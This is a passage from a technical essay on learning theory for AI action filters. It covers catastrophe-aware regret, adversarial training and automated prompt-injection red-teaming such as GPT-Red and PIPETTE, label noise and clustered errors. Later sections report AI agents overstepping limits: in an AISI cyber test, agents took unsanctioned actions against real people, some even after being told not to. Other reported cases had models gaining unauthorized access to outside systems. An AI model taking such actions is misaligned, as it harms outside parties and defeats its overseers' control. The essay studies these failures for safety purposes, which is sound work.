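where z is a modest number such as 100. The cap by itself would be dangerous, because the learner could no longer distinguish a bad risk from an appalling one. They compensate by making it explore more often when the risk is higher, with probability at least q/(zτ), or in every such round once that figure reaches 1.

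With τ = 10⁻²⁰ and z = 100, the learner must explore at least 10% of the time when an option has a risk of 10⁻¹⁹. If the risk is 10⁻¹⁸ or more, the learner always explores instead of deploying the option. The cap changes nothing below 10⁻¹⁸, so the learner's capped and true payoffs from deployment are identical. Since the best option's capped payoff is also at least as high as its true payoff, low regret on the capped problem implies low regret on the real one.

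The rule also limits the total risk. Every deployed action has a risk below zτ = 10⁻¹⁸, so over 10¹² rounds the risks add up to less than one in a million.

The choice of z involves a compromise. A larger cap requires less exploration, but it widens the range of payoffs and slows learning. Carey and Taylor let z grow like T^(1/6) and have the learner explore at least a fraction T^(−1/6) of the time. With high probability, both the regret and the number of exploration steps are then at most of order

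√(K ln K) · T^(5/6),

with no dependence on τ. With ten options and 10¹² rounds, this is about 5% of the rounds if the remaining constants are 1. With 1,000 options it is 83%. They call the bound loose and hoped to bring the exponent nearer to ⅔.

#### What the learner has to know

The theorem applies only if at least one option has zero risk in every round. Carey and Taylor point out that many AI systems can be safe by doing nothing, but a self-driving car in traffic can't.

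The learner also needs an estimate of how often it should explore, which is harder to obtain. The estimate must never be too low, and over the whole run the estimates may add up to at most a fixed multiple H of the correct total. In effect, the company needs an alarm that never misses a dangerous action and stays within a limit on how often it goes off. Such an alarm would already do most of what the filter is meant to do. If one action in a million requires review and H = 100, the alarm can go off for about 100 actions a day. A simple rule such as "review anything that touches a database" might never miss a deletion, but it would probably go off far more often than that.

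An earlier version of the model separates exploration from deployment. The learner first tests its options in simulation or under human review, and concentrates on inputs where it expects catastrophes, so it can learn about rare ones faster. Its guess about where they occur can be poor, as long as it gives every dangerous input at least 1/a of its true share. If the loss from a catastrophe is a million times the largest reward and a = 100, this approach reduces the number of tests that the standard analysis requires by a factor of about 10⁸.

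### Comparing with policies that never cause a catastrophe

Christiano's proposal for learning with catastrophes, also from 2016, changes the comparator. The learner should do as well as the best policy in its class that never makes a catastrophic decision. Rule B is no longer in the comparison, and nobody has to choose a value for C. Christiano judges a learner by its probability of catastrophe and its total reward if no catastrophe occurs.

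During training, the learner can ask a judge whether any sequence of observations and actions is catastrophic, including sequences that never happened. It cannot ask during a real round, since there may be no time. Training can begin before the first real round, so the learner can make its catastrophic errors on imaginary inputs.

Any online learning algorithm can then go through the following process before each real round, which Christiano calls hardening:

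1. Search all possible environments for one in which the current learner would act catastrophically.
2. If there is one, add that case to the training data with a reward of −1, update the learner and return to step 1.
3. If there is none, go on to the real round.

The process ends because the number of discoveries is limited. Suppose the filter applies halving to 1,024 rules, at least one of which never allows a catastrophic action. Each discovery eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so there can be at most ten discoveries. In general, the number of discoveries is at most the number of errors the learner needs to make to learn a catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of real rounds.

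All ten of these mistakes can occur before the company switches the filter on, whereas the mistakes in ordinary halving can come at any time.

The search is the main obstacle. There are about 10¹⁴³ possible commands of 100 characters, even if they use only lower-case letters and spaces. Christiano's practical substitute is *adversarial training*, in which a second AI system, the adversary, looks for inputs that make the learner fail. Whenever it finds one, the learner trains on the failure and the adversary searches again. If the adversary fails a set number of times in a row, the learner goes on to a real round. The hope is that a situation too hard for the adversary to find won't occur in reality. Christiano saw serious problems with this method and didn't expect it to work on its own.

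The judge can also fail, because a powerful system might take a catastrophic action that looks harmless to a person. Christiano therefore wants the judge to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the learner.

#### Is there always a safe policy?

A commenter on the proposal objected to its assumption that some policy avoids catastrophe in every environment. Suppose the environment can behave in any way a computer could simulate, and the judge considers only outcomes. Then for any disastrous outcome, some environment produces it whatever the learner does, so no policy avoids catastrophe in every environment.

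The commenter saw two possible solutions. One is to restrict what the environment can do. The other is to call the learner's actions catastrophic only if the learner could have known that they would cause something terrible. Christiano's definition is already closer to the second, since it requires both a catastrophically bad decision and observations that the learner could reasonably be expected to handle.

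Judging actions solves the problem of unavoidable disasters but weakens the guarantee. If the filter's input doesn't mention that Monday's backup is gone by Tuesday, the judge may excuse the filter for allowing Tuesday's deletion. The company then loses its database even though the filter made no decision that counts as catastrophic.

### What adversarial training has achieved

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested the approach at Redwood Research on a project that Christiano had proposed. A language model continued short stories by one sentence, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any sentence in which a character came to harm. Letting such a sentence through counted as a catastrophe.

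The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 examples, then attacked it in three ways. Contractors wrote harmful sentences that the classifier rated as safe, a language model paraphrased those sentences, and contractors then used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the data it had collected.

After adversarial training, the average time per successful attack rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. But performance on ordinary stories didn't measurably change. Both before and after the training, the classifiers each missed two or three of 2,447 harmful sentences. They missed so few mainly because they blocked sentences readily, including about a quarter of the harmless ones.

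The team later judged that it had fallen well short of its aim of building a classifier that never failed, as far as anyone could tell. After publication, a researcher took about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The final classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of describing an injury. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize the style of the contractors' attacks. It also noted that most of those attacks were borderline cases, so training had included few blatant ones.

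Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.01% and 0.3%. A tester would need about three million random cases without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. This is one reason to use an adversary for testing as well as training.

#### Automated attackers

More recent work has largely replaced the contractors with AI systems. *Chasing Moving Targets* (2025) has one language model play both attacker and defender, so that each improves against the other. In models that already had standard safety training, this improved safety by as much as 95% across 12 benchmarks.

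OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the same idea on a much larger scale. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against a group of defending models, and rewarded the defenders both for resisting attacks and for completing their original tasks. The attacks are prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in an email, web page or file for an AI agent to follow. An injection could lead the company's assistant to propose deleting the database. In one set of new scenarios, GPT-Red found successful attacks on the older model GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human attackers.

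OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, with no loss of general ability. OpenAI hardened GPT-6 Sol in the same way. Bao (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% on tests of whether it follows the right instructions and 97.13% on indirect injections, which arrive through material the model reads.

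These gains are far larger than the doubled search time of 2022, but they are averages over attempts. If each direct injection independently had a 0.05% chance of success, an attacker would have even odds of succeeding at least once after about 1,400 attempts. GPT-Red also kept finding new kinds of attack as OpenAI scaled up training. One of them worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, and training brought this below 10%.

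#### More attacks, less protection

An adversary can also find thousands of failures of only a few kinds. *PIPETTE* (2026) tests whether a larger collection of successful attacks produces a safer agent. It used two automated attackers on the same small model and retrained the model separately on each attacker's results, as Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*.

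| Attacker | Practice tasks broken (of 560) | Attacks collected | Worst result after retraining (40 hard tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 69% | 7,132 | 47.5% hijacked |
| RL-Hammer | 33% | 4,282 | 27.5% hijacked |

The test is small, since the difference is 19 tasks against 11, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition. An attacker that finds a working trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, rewords it again and again. In the halving example, a repeated attack eliminates no further rules.

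Their own method rewards the attacker for using new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and the agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. Attackers who revised their injections over about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks.

Protection against one kind of attack also doesn't always carry over to another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) examines models that rank search results or rate answers. Training them against attacks that swap words made them more resistant to those attacks, but didn't reliably help against attacks that insert new content. Stronger training was sometimes associated with worse results.

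Each of these experiments measures resistance to the attacks it included. Christiano's proof requires a search that misses nothing, and none of the automated attackers is guaranteed to be that thorough.

### When no option is free of catastrophe

Even with a perfect search, the proof requires a rule in the class that never causes a catastrophe. Suppose instead that every rule causes a catastrophe once in a billion actions, and that the company can't add a better rule.

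If every option has a 10⁻⁹ risk of catastrophe in every round, then under cost-weighted regret with C = 10⁶, catastrophes add at least 0.001 per action to the best rule's cost, so L* grows in proportion to T. At a million actions a day, a filter that follows the best rule causes a catastrophe about every 1,000 days. Carey and Taylor's learner avoids this only by never acting, because the risk is far above the limit of 10⁻¹⁸ and each action goes to the reviewer. Christiano's search always finds another catastrophic input, so the learner never reaches its first real round.

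All three work if we assume realizability for catastrophic errors alone, meaning that some rule in the class never makes one. This is weaker than ordinary realizability, because rule A satisfies it while making 10,000 mistakes a day. A rule that blocks everything also satisfies it if blocking is never catastrophic. If 99% of proposed actions are harmless, that rule's loss is 0.99 per action, slightly less than rule B's when C = 10⁶. But blocking an urgent security update can be catastrophic, so the class may contain no rule that is safe on every input.

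## Whether the best hypothesis's errors can be removed

Before the company adds rules to the filter, it needs to know why the best existing rule errs. Suppose the best of 1,000 rules disagrees with the human reviewer on a quarter of all actions. The rule may be wrong that often, or it may be perfect and the reviewer may mislabel a quarter of the actions. In both cases M* is about 250,000 after a million actions and the regret bounds are the same, but the filter can let through very different numbers of harmful actions.

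### Random mistakes in the labels

Suppose one rule in the class is always right, and each label that reaches the filter is wrong with probability at most γ, independently of the other labels, where γ is below ½. Ben-David and colleagues count the learner's *true mistakes*, the rounds in which its prediction differs from the correct label rather than the reported one. For a finite class they prove that

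expected true mistakes ≤ ln N / (1 − 2√(γ(1 − γ))).

This bound doesn't include T, so it doesn't grow as the filter runs longer. With γ = 25%, it is at most 8 ln N, or about 55 for 1,000 rules. The reviewer mislabels about 250,000 of every million actions, so the filter can become far more reliable than the person it learns from.

The algorithm is randomized weighted majority with a fixed learning rate. For γ = 25%, each disagreement with the reported label cuts a rule's weight to 0.58 of its previous value. The bound follows from comparing every rule with the right one:

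1. Divide each rule's weight by the right rule's weight. These relative weights add up to N at the start, and their total can never fall below 1, because the right rule always contributes 1.
2. Take a rule that gives the wrong answer in some round. If the reported label is correct, the rule's relative weight shrinks by a factor of 0.58. If the label is wrong, the right rule takes the penalty instead, and the relative weight grows by a factor of 1.73. On average the factor is ¾ × 0.58 + ¼ × 1.73, or about 0.866.
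3. Let p be the share of the weight on rules that give the wrong answer, which is also the filter's probability of a true mistake. The total relative weight then shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 0.134p, so its logarithm falls on average by at least 0.134p.
4. The logarithm starts at ln N and can't go below 0. The p's therefore add up to at most ln N / 0.134 in expectation.

The noise can be heavy, but its rate must stay below ½ by some margin. At γ = 49%, the bound for 1,000 rules is about 34,500.

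For infinite classes the bound replaces ln N with d ln T, and for some of these classes the ln T factor is unavoidable. Suppose exactly one of infinitely many commands is harmful. If the labels are correct, the filter makes at most one mistake, but Ben-David and colleagues show that with noisy labels an opponent can force on the order of ln T true mistakes. Roughly, some harmless commands will get several false "harmful" labels in a row by chance, and the longest such run grows as the filter sees more commands, so the filter needs more and more evidence before it can trust any "harmful" label. The true error rate still tends to zero, but the total number of true mistakes grows without limit.

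### Systematic mistakes in the labels

Labels can be useful even when they are wrong for most harmful actions. *Robust Online Classification* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2023) compares the labels a reviewer would give an action if it were safe with those the reviewer would give if it were harmful. Suppose the reviewer flags 30% of harmful actions and 5% of safe ones. Harmful actions then get the wrong label 70% of the time, but a flag is still evidence of harm. If a learner knows these two rates and has 1,000 rules, the paper's theorem limits its expected number of mistakes, measured against the true labels, to about 900 for any number of rounds T.

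Wu and colleagues prove that when the gap between the two distributions of labels is small, the best achievable number of true mistakes is inversely proportional to the gap in the worst case, apart from factors that depend on log N. This number therefore grows without limit as the gap closes.

If the reviewer has a blind spot, the labels can't reveal the errors it causes. Suppose the reviewer never recognizes payments to a cloned supplier account and labels all of them safe. The labels would be the same if these payments really were safe. A rule with the same blind spot fits every label, so the measured M* is zero. A filter that learns this rule has zero regret on the reported labels but approves all of these fraudulent payments. Its true errors grow with T, and the company's records don't show them.

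*Online Learning of Noisy Data with Kernels* (2010) cites earlier results on *malicious noise*, where an adversary may alter some fraction of the training examples in any way. Learning is then impossible unless that fraction is about as small as the learner's target error rate. A company that wants an error rate of 0.1% might cope with a reviewer who mislabels 25% of actions at random, but not with an attacker who controls 1% of the examples.

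### Adding more rules

If the reviewer is right and the best rule is wrong, averaging over more labels won't remove the rule's errors. A richer class of rules can lower M* only if the input contains the relevant fact, and it also raises the regret term. If the filter's input doesn't show whether a backup exists, every rule has to treat Monday's deletion and Tuesday's alike, so the company has to add that information to the input instead of adding more rules.

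Suppose the company sorts actions into 1,000 kinds. A small class has 1,000 rules, each of which labels one kind harmful and the rest safe. A large class contains every possible labelling of the 1,000 kinds, which gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules and ln N = 693. Say the best small rule errs on 1% of actions and the best large rule on 0.1%. The bound M* + √(2M* ln N) + ln N then gives:

| Actions (T) | Bound on mistakes, small class | Bound on mistakes, large class |
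|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | 731 |
| 10,000 | 144 | 821 |
| 100,000 | 1,124 | 1,165 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,379 | 2,871 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,003,724 | 112,467 |

The large class overtakes the small one after about 105,000 actions, or two and a half hours at a million actions a day. This estimate compares upper bounds, so the real crossover could come earlier or later. But some early loss is unavoidable if the correct labels of the 1,000 kinds could be anything, because any learner would then mislabel, on average, about half of the kinds the first time they appear.

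For this company the larger class is clearly better, at least if the early mistakes are repairable, but the filter will still make about a thousand mistakes a day in the long run. The company could reach M* = 0 by using the class of all possible rules, which contains a perfect one whenever each input has a single correct label. But that class gives no protection against mistakes, because an opponent who keeps proposing new actions can make a deterministic filter wrong every time while some rule still fits all the labels.

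Much simpler classes can also cause trouble. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) gives the standard example of thresholds on an interval (the real-valued spending limits of earlier sections), which have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension.

### Inputs that an opponent can't choose exactly

The opponent defeats spending limits by bisection, which requires placing each payment in an ever smaller interval. After 20 steps, the interval is about a millionth of the original range. In *smoothed* online learning, the opponent can't place inputs this precisely. It chooses a probability distribution in each round, and the input is drawn at random from that distribution. The sequence is σ-smooth if no set of inputs gets more than 1/σ times the probability it would have under some fixed distribution, such as the uniform one. If the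 fixed distribution is uniform and σ = 0.001, each draw has less than a one in a thousand chance of landing in that last interval.

Finite VC dimension is then enough for sublinear regret. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) gives the bound as √(T · V · log(T/σ)), where V is the VC dimension. For spending limits, with a million payments and σ = 0.001, the bound is about 4,600. It rises only to about 5,300 if the opponent can concentrate its choices a thousand times more. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) had already proved regret bounds that depend only on V and σ, even when the opponent adjusts the distribution in response to everything that has happened so far.

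Smoothness lets the company use richer classes, but it doesn't reduce M*. It's also a more natural assumption for ordinary invoices than for emails that an attacker can write word by word.

Errors can continue indefinitely even when the inputs are uniformly random and a perfect rule exists. Suppose each payment is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, and is harmful if it exceeds a limit drawn the same way. The best filter sets its own limit halfway between the largest payment labelled safe so far and the smallest labelled harmful. Its chance of an error in round t is 1/(2(t + 1)). The expected number of errors is therefore about seven in the first million payments and only about three more by the billionth, but it grows without bound.

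### Finitely many errors, with no known last one

Wu and Santhanam (2020) prove in *Prediction with Eventual Almost Sure Guarantees* that no filter can do fundamentally better here. For any method it uses, there are real-valued limits for which the probability of making only finitely many errors is less than 1. But if the true limit is rational, there is a method that always stops making errors eventually, even though there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every real number.

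The difference is that the rational numbers can be put in a numbered list. A filter can use the first limit on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Each error eliminates at least one limit, so if the true one is in position m, the filter makes at most m − 1 errors. *Universal Learning Theory* (Hutter, 2011) describes this method and another that learns much faster. The second method gives the limit in position i a starting weight of 1/(i + 1)², predicts the label backed by more total weight, and deletes every limit that errs. The total weight starts below 1 and at least halves with each error, while the true limit keeps its weight of 1/(m + 1)², so the filter makes at most 2 log₂(m + 1) errors. For m = 1,000,000, that is at most 39 errors instead of 999,999.

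The company doesn't know m, so it doesn't know the bound either. Wu and Santhanam treat announcing, with a chosen level of confidence, that the last error has been made as a separate and harder problem. A learner can't do this for rational limits. After any number of payments, some limit slightly above 0.5 would very probably have produced the same labels as 0.5. When the next payment falls between the two, the filter's decision will be wrong under one of them.

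*When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2023) extends the idea from a list of rules to a list of classes. A finite error bound that depends on the true rule, but not on the inputs, exists exactly when the full class can be split into a numbered list of classes that each have finite Littlestone dimension. Lu's algorithm runs one learner per class and scores each learner by adding its errors so far to its position on the list. It always follows the learner with the lowest score. If the true rule is in class k, with dimension d_k, that class's learner never scores above d_k + k. The algorithm therefore never uses a learner beyond position d_k + k, and it stops following any learner whose score exceeds d_k + k. Lu's bound on the total number of errors is (d_k + k)².

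For example, let class k contain the limits between 0 and 1 with k decimal places. If the true limit has two decimals, there are 101 candidates with d = 6, and the bound is 64 errors. If it has four decimals, the bound is 289. The company can thus include ever finer rules without raising the bound, which depends only on the first class that contains the true limit.

When no rule on the list is perfect, though, Lu guarantees only a regret bound that grows roughly like √T, and the best rule's own errors are added to that.

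Even a list of every computable law has the same limitation. Solomonoff's *universal predictor* uses such a list to predict a sequence, giving more weight to laws with shorter programs. Hutter proves in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* that the predictor makes at most 2 ln(1/w) errors when the sequence follows a deterministic law of weight w. If the law's shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the bound is 1,386 errors. No computer can run the predictor exactly.

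If the law involves chance, Hutter's bound limits only how many more errors the universal predictor makes than a predictor that knows the true probabilities. Suppose the law again has a 1,000-bit program and the informed predictor makes a million errors in a billion rounds. The universal predictor then makes at most about 53,000 more. The million errors remain because they come from the world's randomness rather than from a hypothesis missing from the list.

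### Rules that leave some labels open

A rule can avoid errors on unpredictable cases by allowing more than one label. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies rules that assign a set of possible labels to each input. One example is the motion of a car, where physics limits what can happen next but the driver still has choices. A filter's rule could label encrypted attachments "either" and give a definite label to everything else. If coin tosses determine the attachments' true labels, every rule that gives a single label is wrong on about half of them, but a rule that labels them "either" is never wrong on them.

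The learner also predicts sets. A prediction counts as correct if it includes the label that occurs and no label that the true rule excludes. Without the second condition, the learner could always be correct by answering "either".

Kosoy proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, the smallest achievable number of mistakes over T rounds either stays below a constant, grows like √T, or grows in proportion to T, depending on the class.

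The √T rate doesn't occur in the ordinary realizable setting, where the number of mistakes is either bounded or linear in T, but it does occur in one of Kosoy's examples. In that example, one unknown command is always harmful, and any other command can be safe on one occasion and harmful on another. If the filter answers "either" for the always-harmful command, it makes a mistake but gets no sign of it, because "harmful" was one of the labels it predicted.

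A simple strategy keeps the number of mistakes to about 2√T. The filter answers "either" until a command has appeared √T times, always with the label "harmful", and answers "harmful" from then on. It makes at most about √T mistakes on the special command. It makes at most one mistake on any other command, because a single "safe" label shows that the command is open. Each of those mistakes requires √T appearances of the command, so at most √T commands can cause one. Over a million rounds, the filter makes at most about 2,000 mistakes, compared with Kosoy's lower bound of 1,000.

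The same three rates hold when a learner gets feedback on only one of its two possible predictions. This would be the filter's situation if the reviewer checked only the actions the filter allowed.

The company still has to allow or block an encrypted attachment whose label is open, and a wrong choice can do just as much damage even though it no longer counts as a mistake in the theory. Kosoy's theorems also assume that the true rule is in the class. The case in which it isn't remains unsolved, and early attempts suggest that the classical methods don't extend to it.

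### A perfect rule isn't enough

Even if the company finds a class that contains a perfect rule, the filter still has to learn which rule that is. When two rules fit all the past labels but disagree about an action, the filter can only guess. If either could be the perfect rule, any way of guessing has at least a 50% chance of being wrong in the worse of the two cases.

Asking for help doesn't solve this unless the filter keeps asking frequently. Plaut and colleagues prove this in a setting that is favourable in most respects. Inputs are independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1, and the mentor never errs and follows a very simple rule, taking one action inside some interval and the other action outside it. The setting lacks only local generalization, the assumption that makes it nearly safe to copy what the mentor did in a similar case. Without it, a single wrong action can make catastrophe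 certain. The probability of catastrophe then tends to 1 in the worst case for any agent whose number of queries grows more slowly than T.

With 100 million inputs and 10,000 queries, the proof divides the inputs into about a million equal sections and picks one at random as the mentor's interval, which will contain about 100 inputs. The queries reach at most 1% of the sections, so the agent has at least a 99% chance of never seeing the mentor act inside the interval. If the agent then treats all unqueried sections alike, it is wrong about the first input in the interval, and if it instead guesses which section is the interval, it is almost certainly wrong about the section it picks.

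This is why Plaut and colleagues' positive results need an assumption that makes the remaining errors nearly harmless.

### A system that can't represent its user

A missing rule becomes more dangerous as the learner becomes more powerful. Kosoy has considered AI systems that learn their users' beliefs and preferences and act on them. A regret bound can work well for such a system if the system's hypotheses include an accurate model of the user. If the user's beliefs are too complex for the system to model, the bound guarantees nothing. Kosoy warns that there may be a middle range of capability in which a system can cause a catastrophe but can't yet model its user well enough to recognize that it shouldn't.

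Kosoy's remedy is to require, in addition to low regret, that running the system not leave the user worse off than not running it. The test compares two worlds, using some future event such as the arrival of a better system. Until that event, the learner acts in one world and a fairly safe default policy acts in the other. Afterwards, the best policy by the user's own standards takes over in both. The system is dangerous to the extent that the learner's world has lower expected utility. The comparison covers later opportunities as well as immediate harm, so a learner can't pass by avoiding immediate harm while ruining what the better system could have achieved.

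The system might meet this requirement without a complete model of the user. It could test its predictions on a random sample of the user's answers, take only actions that these tests support, and otherwise follow the default. Kosoy also notes that this may fail, because a user may change an answer after hearing a counterargument, and no sample of answers can rule out such a counterargument.

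## How ordinary errors turn into catastrophes

The filter will probably keep making some errors however carefully the company chooses its rules. If its error rate is ε and a share h of those errors are catastrophic, it causes εh catastrophes per action on average. At the usual error rate of 0.1%, the filter makes a thousand errors a day, so it causes an average of 1,000h catastrophes a day.

| Share of errors that are catastrophic (h) | Average time between catastrophes |
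|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 day |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 2,700 years |

An error rate of 0.1% is compatible with every row. Which row applies depends on where the errors occur and how many it takes to cause lasting damage. The company also wants to know which row applies before its first catastrophe.

### Where the errors fall

Suppose 1,000 of the million daily actions are irreversible, such as deletions without a backup. At an error rate of 0.1%, the filter makes 1,000 errors a day, but the number that involve irreversible actions can vary. If errors are spread evenly across all actions, about one does. If the filter is wrong about half of the irreversible actions, 500 do. If it judges all of them correctly, none do.

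Language models' errors are unevenly distributed. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answer 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average falls to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%) when they must be consistently right across repeated tries and related variants. So a model that gets about 3% of answers wrong is unreliable on about 14% of these simple tasks.

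If a family counts as consistent only when all sixteen answers are right (four tries at each of four variants), independent errors at a 3% rate would leave only 61% of families consistent. A consistency rate of 86% would then mean that errors tend to recur in the same families.

Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helps much less with perception than with text. That share partly reflects how many of the questions involve images. The questions are also harder for models than a random sample of simple tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one of five models had failed.

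*Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) measures concentration more directly, in small models that read the elements on a computer screen. On new screens, 93.2% of one model's errors fall on elements it had already misread during calibration, although these make up only 36% of what it reads. Its error rate on those elements is about 24 times its rate on the rest. A model from another family also repeats its misreadings more often than chance would predict, but by a much smaller margin.

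If the filter's errors followed the same pattern, 932 of its thousand daily errors would fall on 360,000 recognizable actions and only 68 on the other 640,000. This favours building catastrophes into the loss or the comparator, since the company could impose a heavier penalty or a stricter rule where the filter is weak. Sending all 360,000 actions to people would be expensive, requiring 360 reviewers at 1,000 actions each, and the remaining 68 errors could still include the one that deletes the database.

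#### Whether errors become rarer when more is at stake

If the error rate on irreversible actions were a hundred times lower than average, the filter would make one such error every hundred days instead of one a day. Buhl and colleagues thought a similar pattern was plausible for the human judges in their debates. An incident in July 2026 is a reason not to count on that pattern with AI agents.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several models on a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, in ten of which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of the 43 runs with its model Claude Mythos 5, which leaves one in the 79 runs with other models. *Investigating alignment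 failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the most serious run, Mythos 5 described the person it was targeting as part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped it. They replayed the situation with simulated tools and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. They let the model continue its task in some replays and asked it directly about the target in others.

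With about four pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when it was doing the task, it went ahead in every sample, even with all 16 pieces. Explicitly telling it not to attack worked much better, but it still went ahead in three of 25 samples. Five of the six other models compared also often took actions that they said, when asked, would do harm.

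The harmful behaviour stayed equally common even as the evidence of harm grew, which supports the view that irreversible errors call for a different measure. Questioning the model before it acts is also a limited safeguard, because without the added evidence Mythos 5 often gave the wrong answer about whether the target was real. These results come from cybersecurity challenges, and Järviniemi and colleagues don't show that they extend to other kinds of work.

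### How many errors it takes

A single error is often harmless. Suppose the company keeps frequent backups and separates important permissions, so that lasting damage requires three errors within 100 actions. The filter's million daily actions make 10,000 blocks of 100. If errors are independent, the probability of exactly three in a block is

C(100, 3) × 0.001³ × 0.999⁹⁷ ≈ 0.000147.

Blocks with four or more errors add about 0.000004, so the company can expect about 1.5 dangerous clusters a day. (Counting any 100 consecutive actions, instead of fixed blocks, gives between four and five.)

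A thousand errors produce 1.5 clusters. If the error rate falls by a factor of ten, to 0.01%, clusters become about 900 times rarer, and the company can expect one roughly every 20 months. This case favours the view that average performance is enough, because when errors are independent, the average error rate is a reliable guide to the danger, and any reduction in it lowers the danger disproportionately.

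#### Shared causes

Without independence, the same thousand errors can produce almost any number of clusters.

| How the errors arrive | Errors a day | Blocks with three or more errors |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one in every 1,000 actions | 1,000 | 0 |
| Independently | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| One block in 500 has half its actions wrong, the rest none | 1,000 | 20 |
| Always three in the same block | 1,000 | 333 |

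A shared cause might be a faulty software update, a new kind of attachment or an attacker who keeps exploiting a weakness. Even if shared causes account for few of the errors, they can cause most of the clusters. Suppose 99% of errors are independent and only 1%, or ten a day, arrive in threes. Those ten errors add about 3.3 clusters a day, more than twice as many as all the others produce by chance. If the company then makes the independent errors ten times rarer, it eliminates nearly all the chance clusters, but the 3.3 from shared causes remain.

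Shared causes of failure also weaken layers of checks, as they did for the repeated checks on an agent's candidate actions. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, uses a classical bound on the probability that two checks both fail. If they fail with probabilities p and q, the probability that both fail lies between max(0, p + q − 1) and the smaller of p and q. If each check misses one dangerous action in 1,000, the probability that both miss a dangerous action is between zero and one in 1,000.

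#### Driverless cars

Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in American cities, have a good average safety record. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that an independent study of roughly 50 million driverless miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports crash rates lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco.

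In its own analysis of 271 million miles, Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). An 82% reduction implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

The same cars also made one kind of mistake in clusters. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, one car drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix on April 11, and five such events followed on April 19. On May 18, seven cars entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. If these 13 entries had fallen on random days between April 11 and May 18, the chance of seven or more falling on the same day would have been about one in two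 million.

The obvious explanation is that the cars run the same software and met the same closures, so when one car drives past the cones, the next is likely to do the same. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect. The software sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

Because the cars share software, one update can also correct all of them. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the cars on June 16 and finished by June 29. The low-stakes setting assumes this kind of retraining, which here came about six weeks after the May entries. But the correction was incomplete. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that California restricted the cars again on November 11 after repeated entries into work zones, which the state considered "an imminent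 hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets.

The injury figures support the view that average performance is enough. Human drivers crash about three times as often as these cars, so few people would want to go back to them because of what happened in the construction zones. But the closures are a reason to measure errors that can occur together separately, since seven cars made the same mistake in one day despite a good average over 271 million miles.

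#### Four incidents with one cause

An average can depend heavily on what it includes, as security tests of Anthropic's models show. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. A scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious, so the average is about one incident per 120 million transcripts.

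One partner had built the evaluations that produced all four incidents. The partner told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic had found three of the four in an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts in which internet access seemed possible, a rate of one in 47,000. The rate in the smaller group is about 2,500 times higher, so the overall average would greatly underestimate the risk after another misconfiguration.

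### What tests can reveal beforehand

Suppose the filter passes n realistic tests without a catastrophic error. If its true catastrophe rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn),

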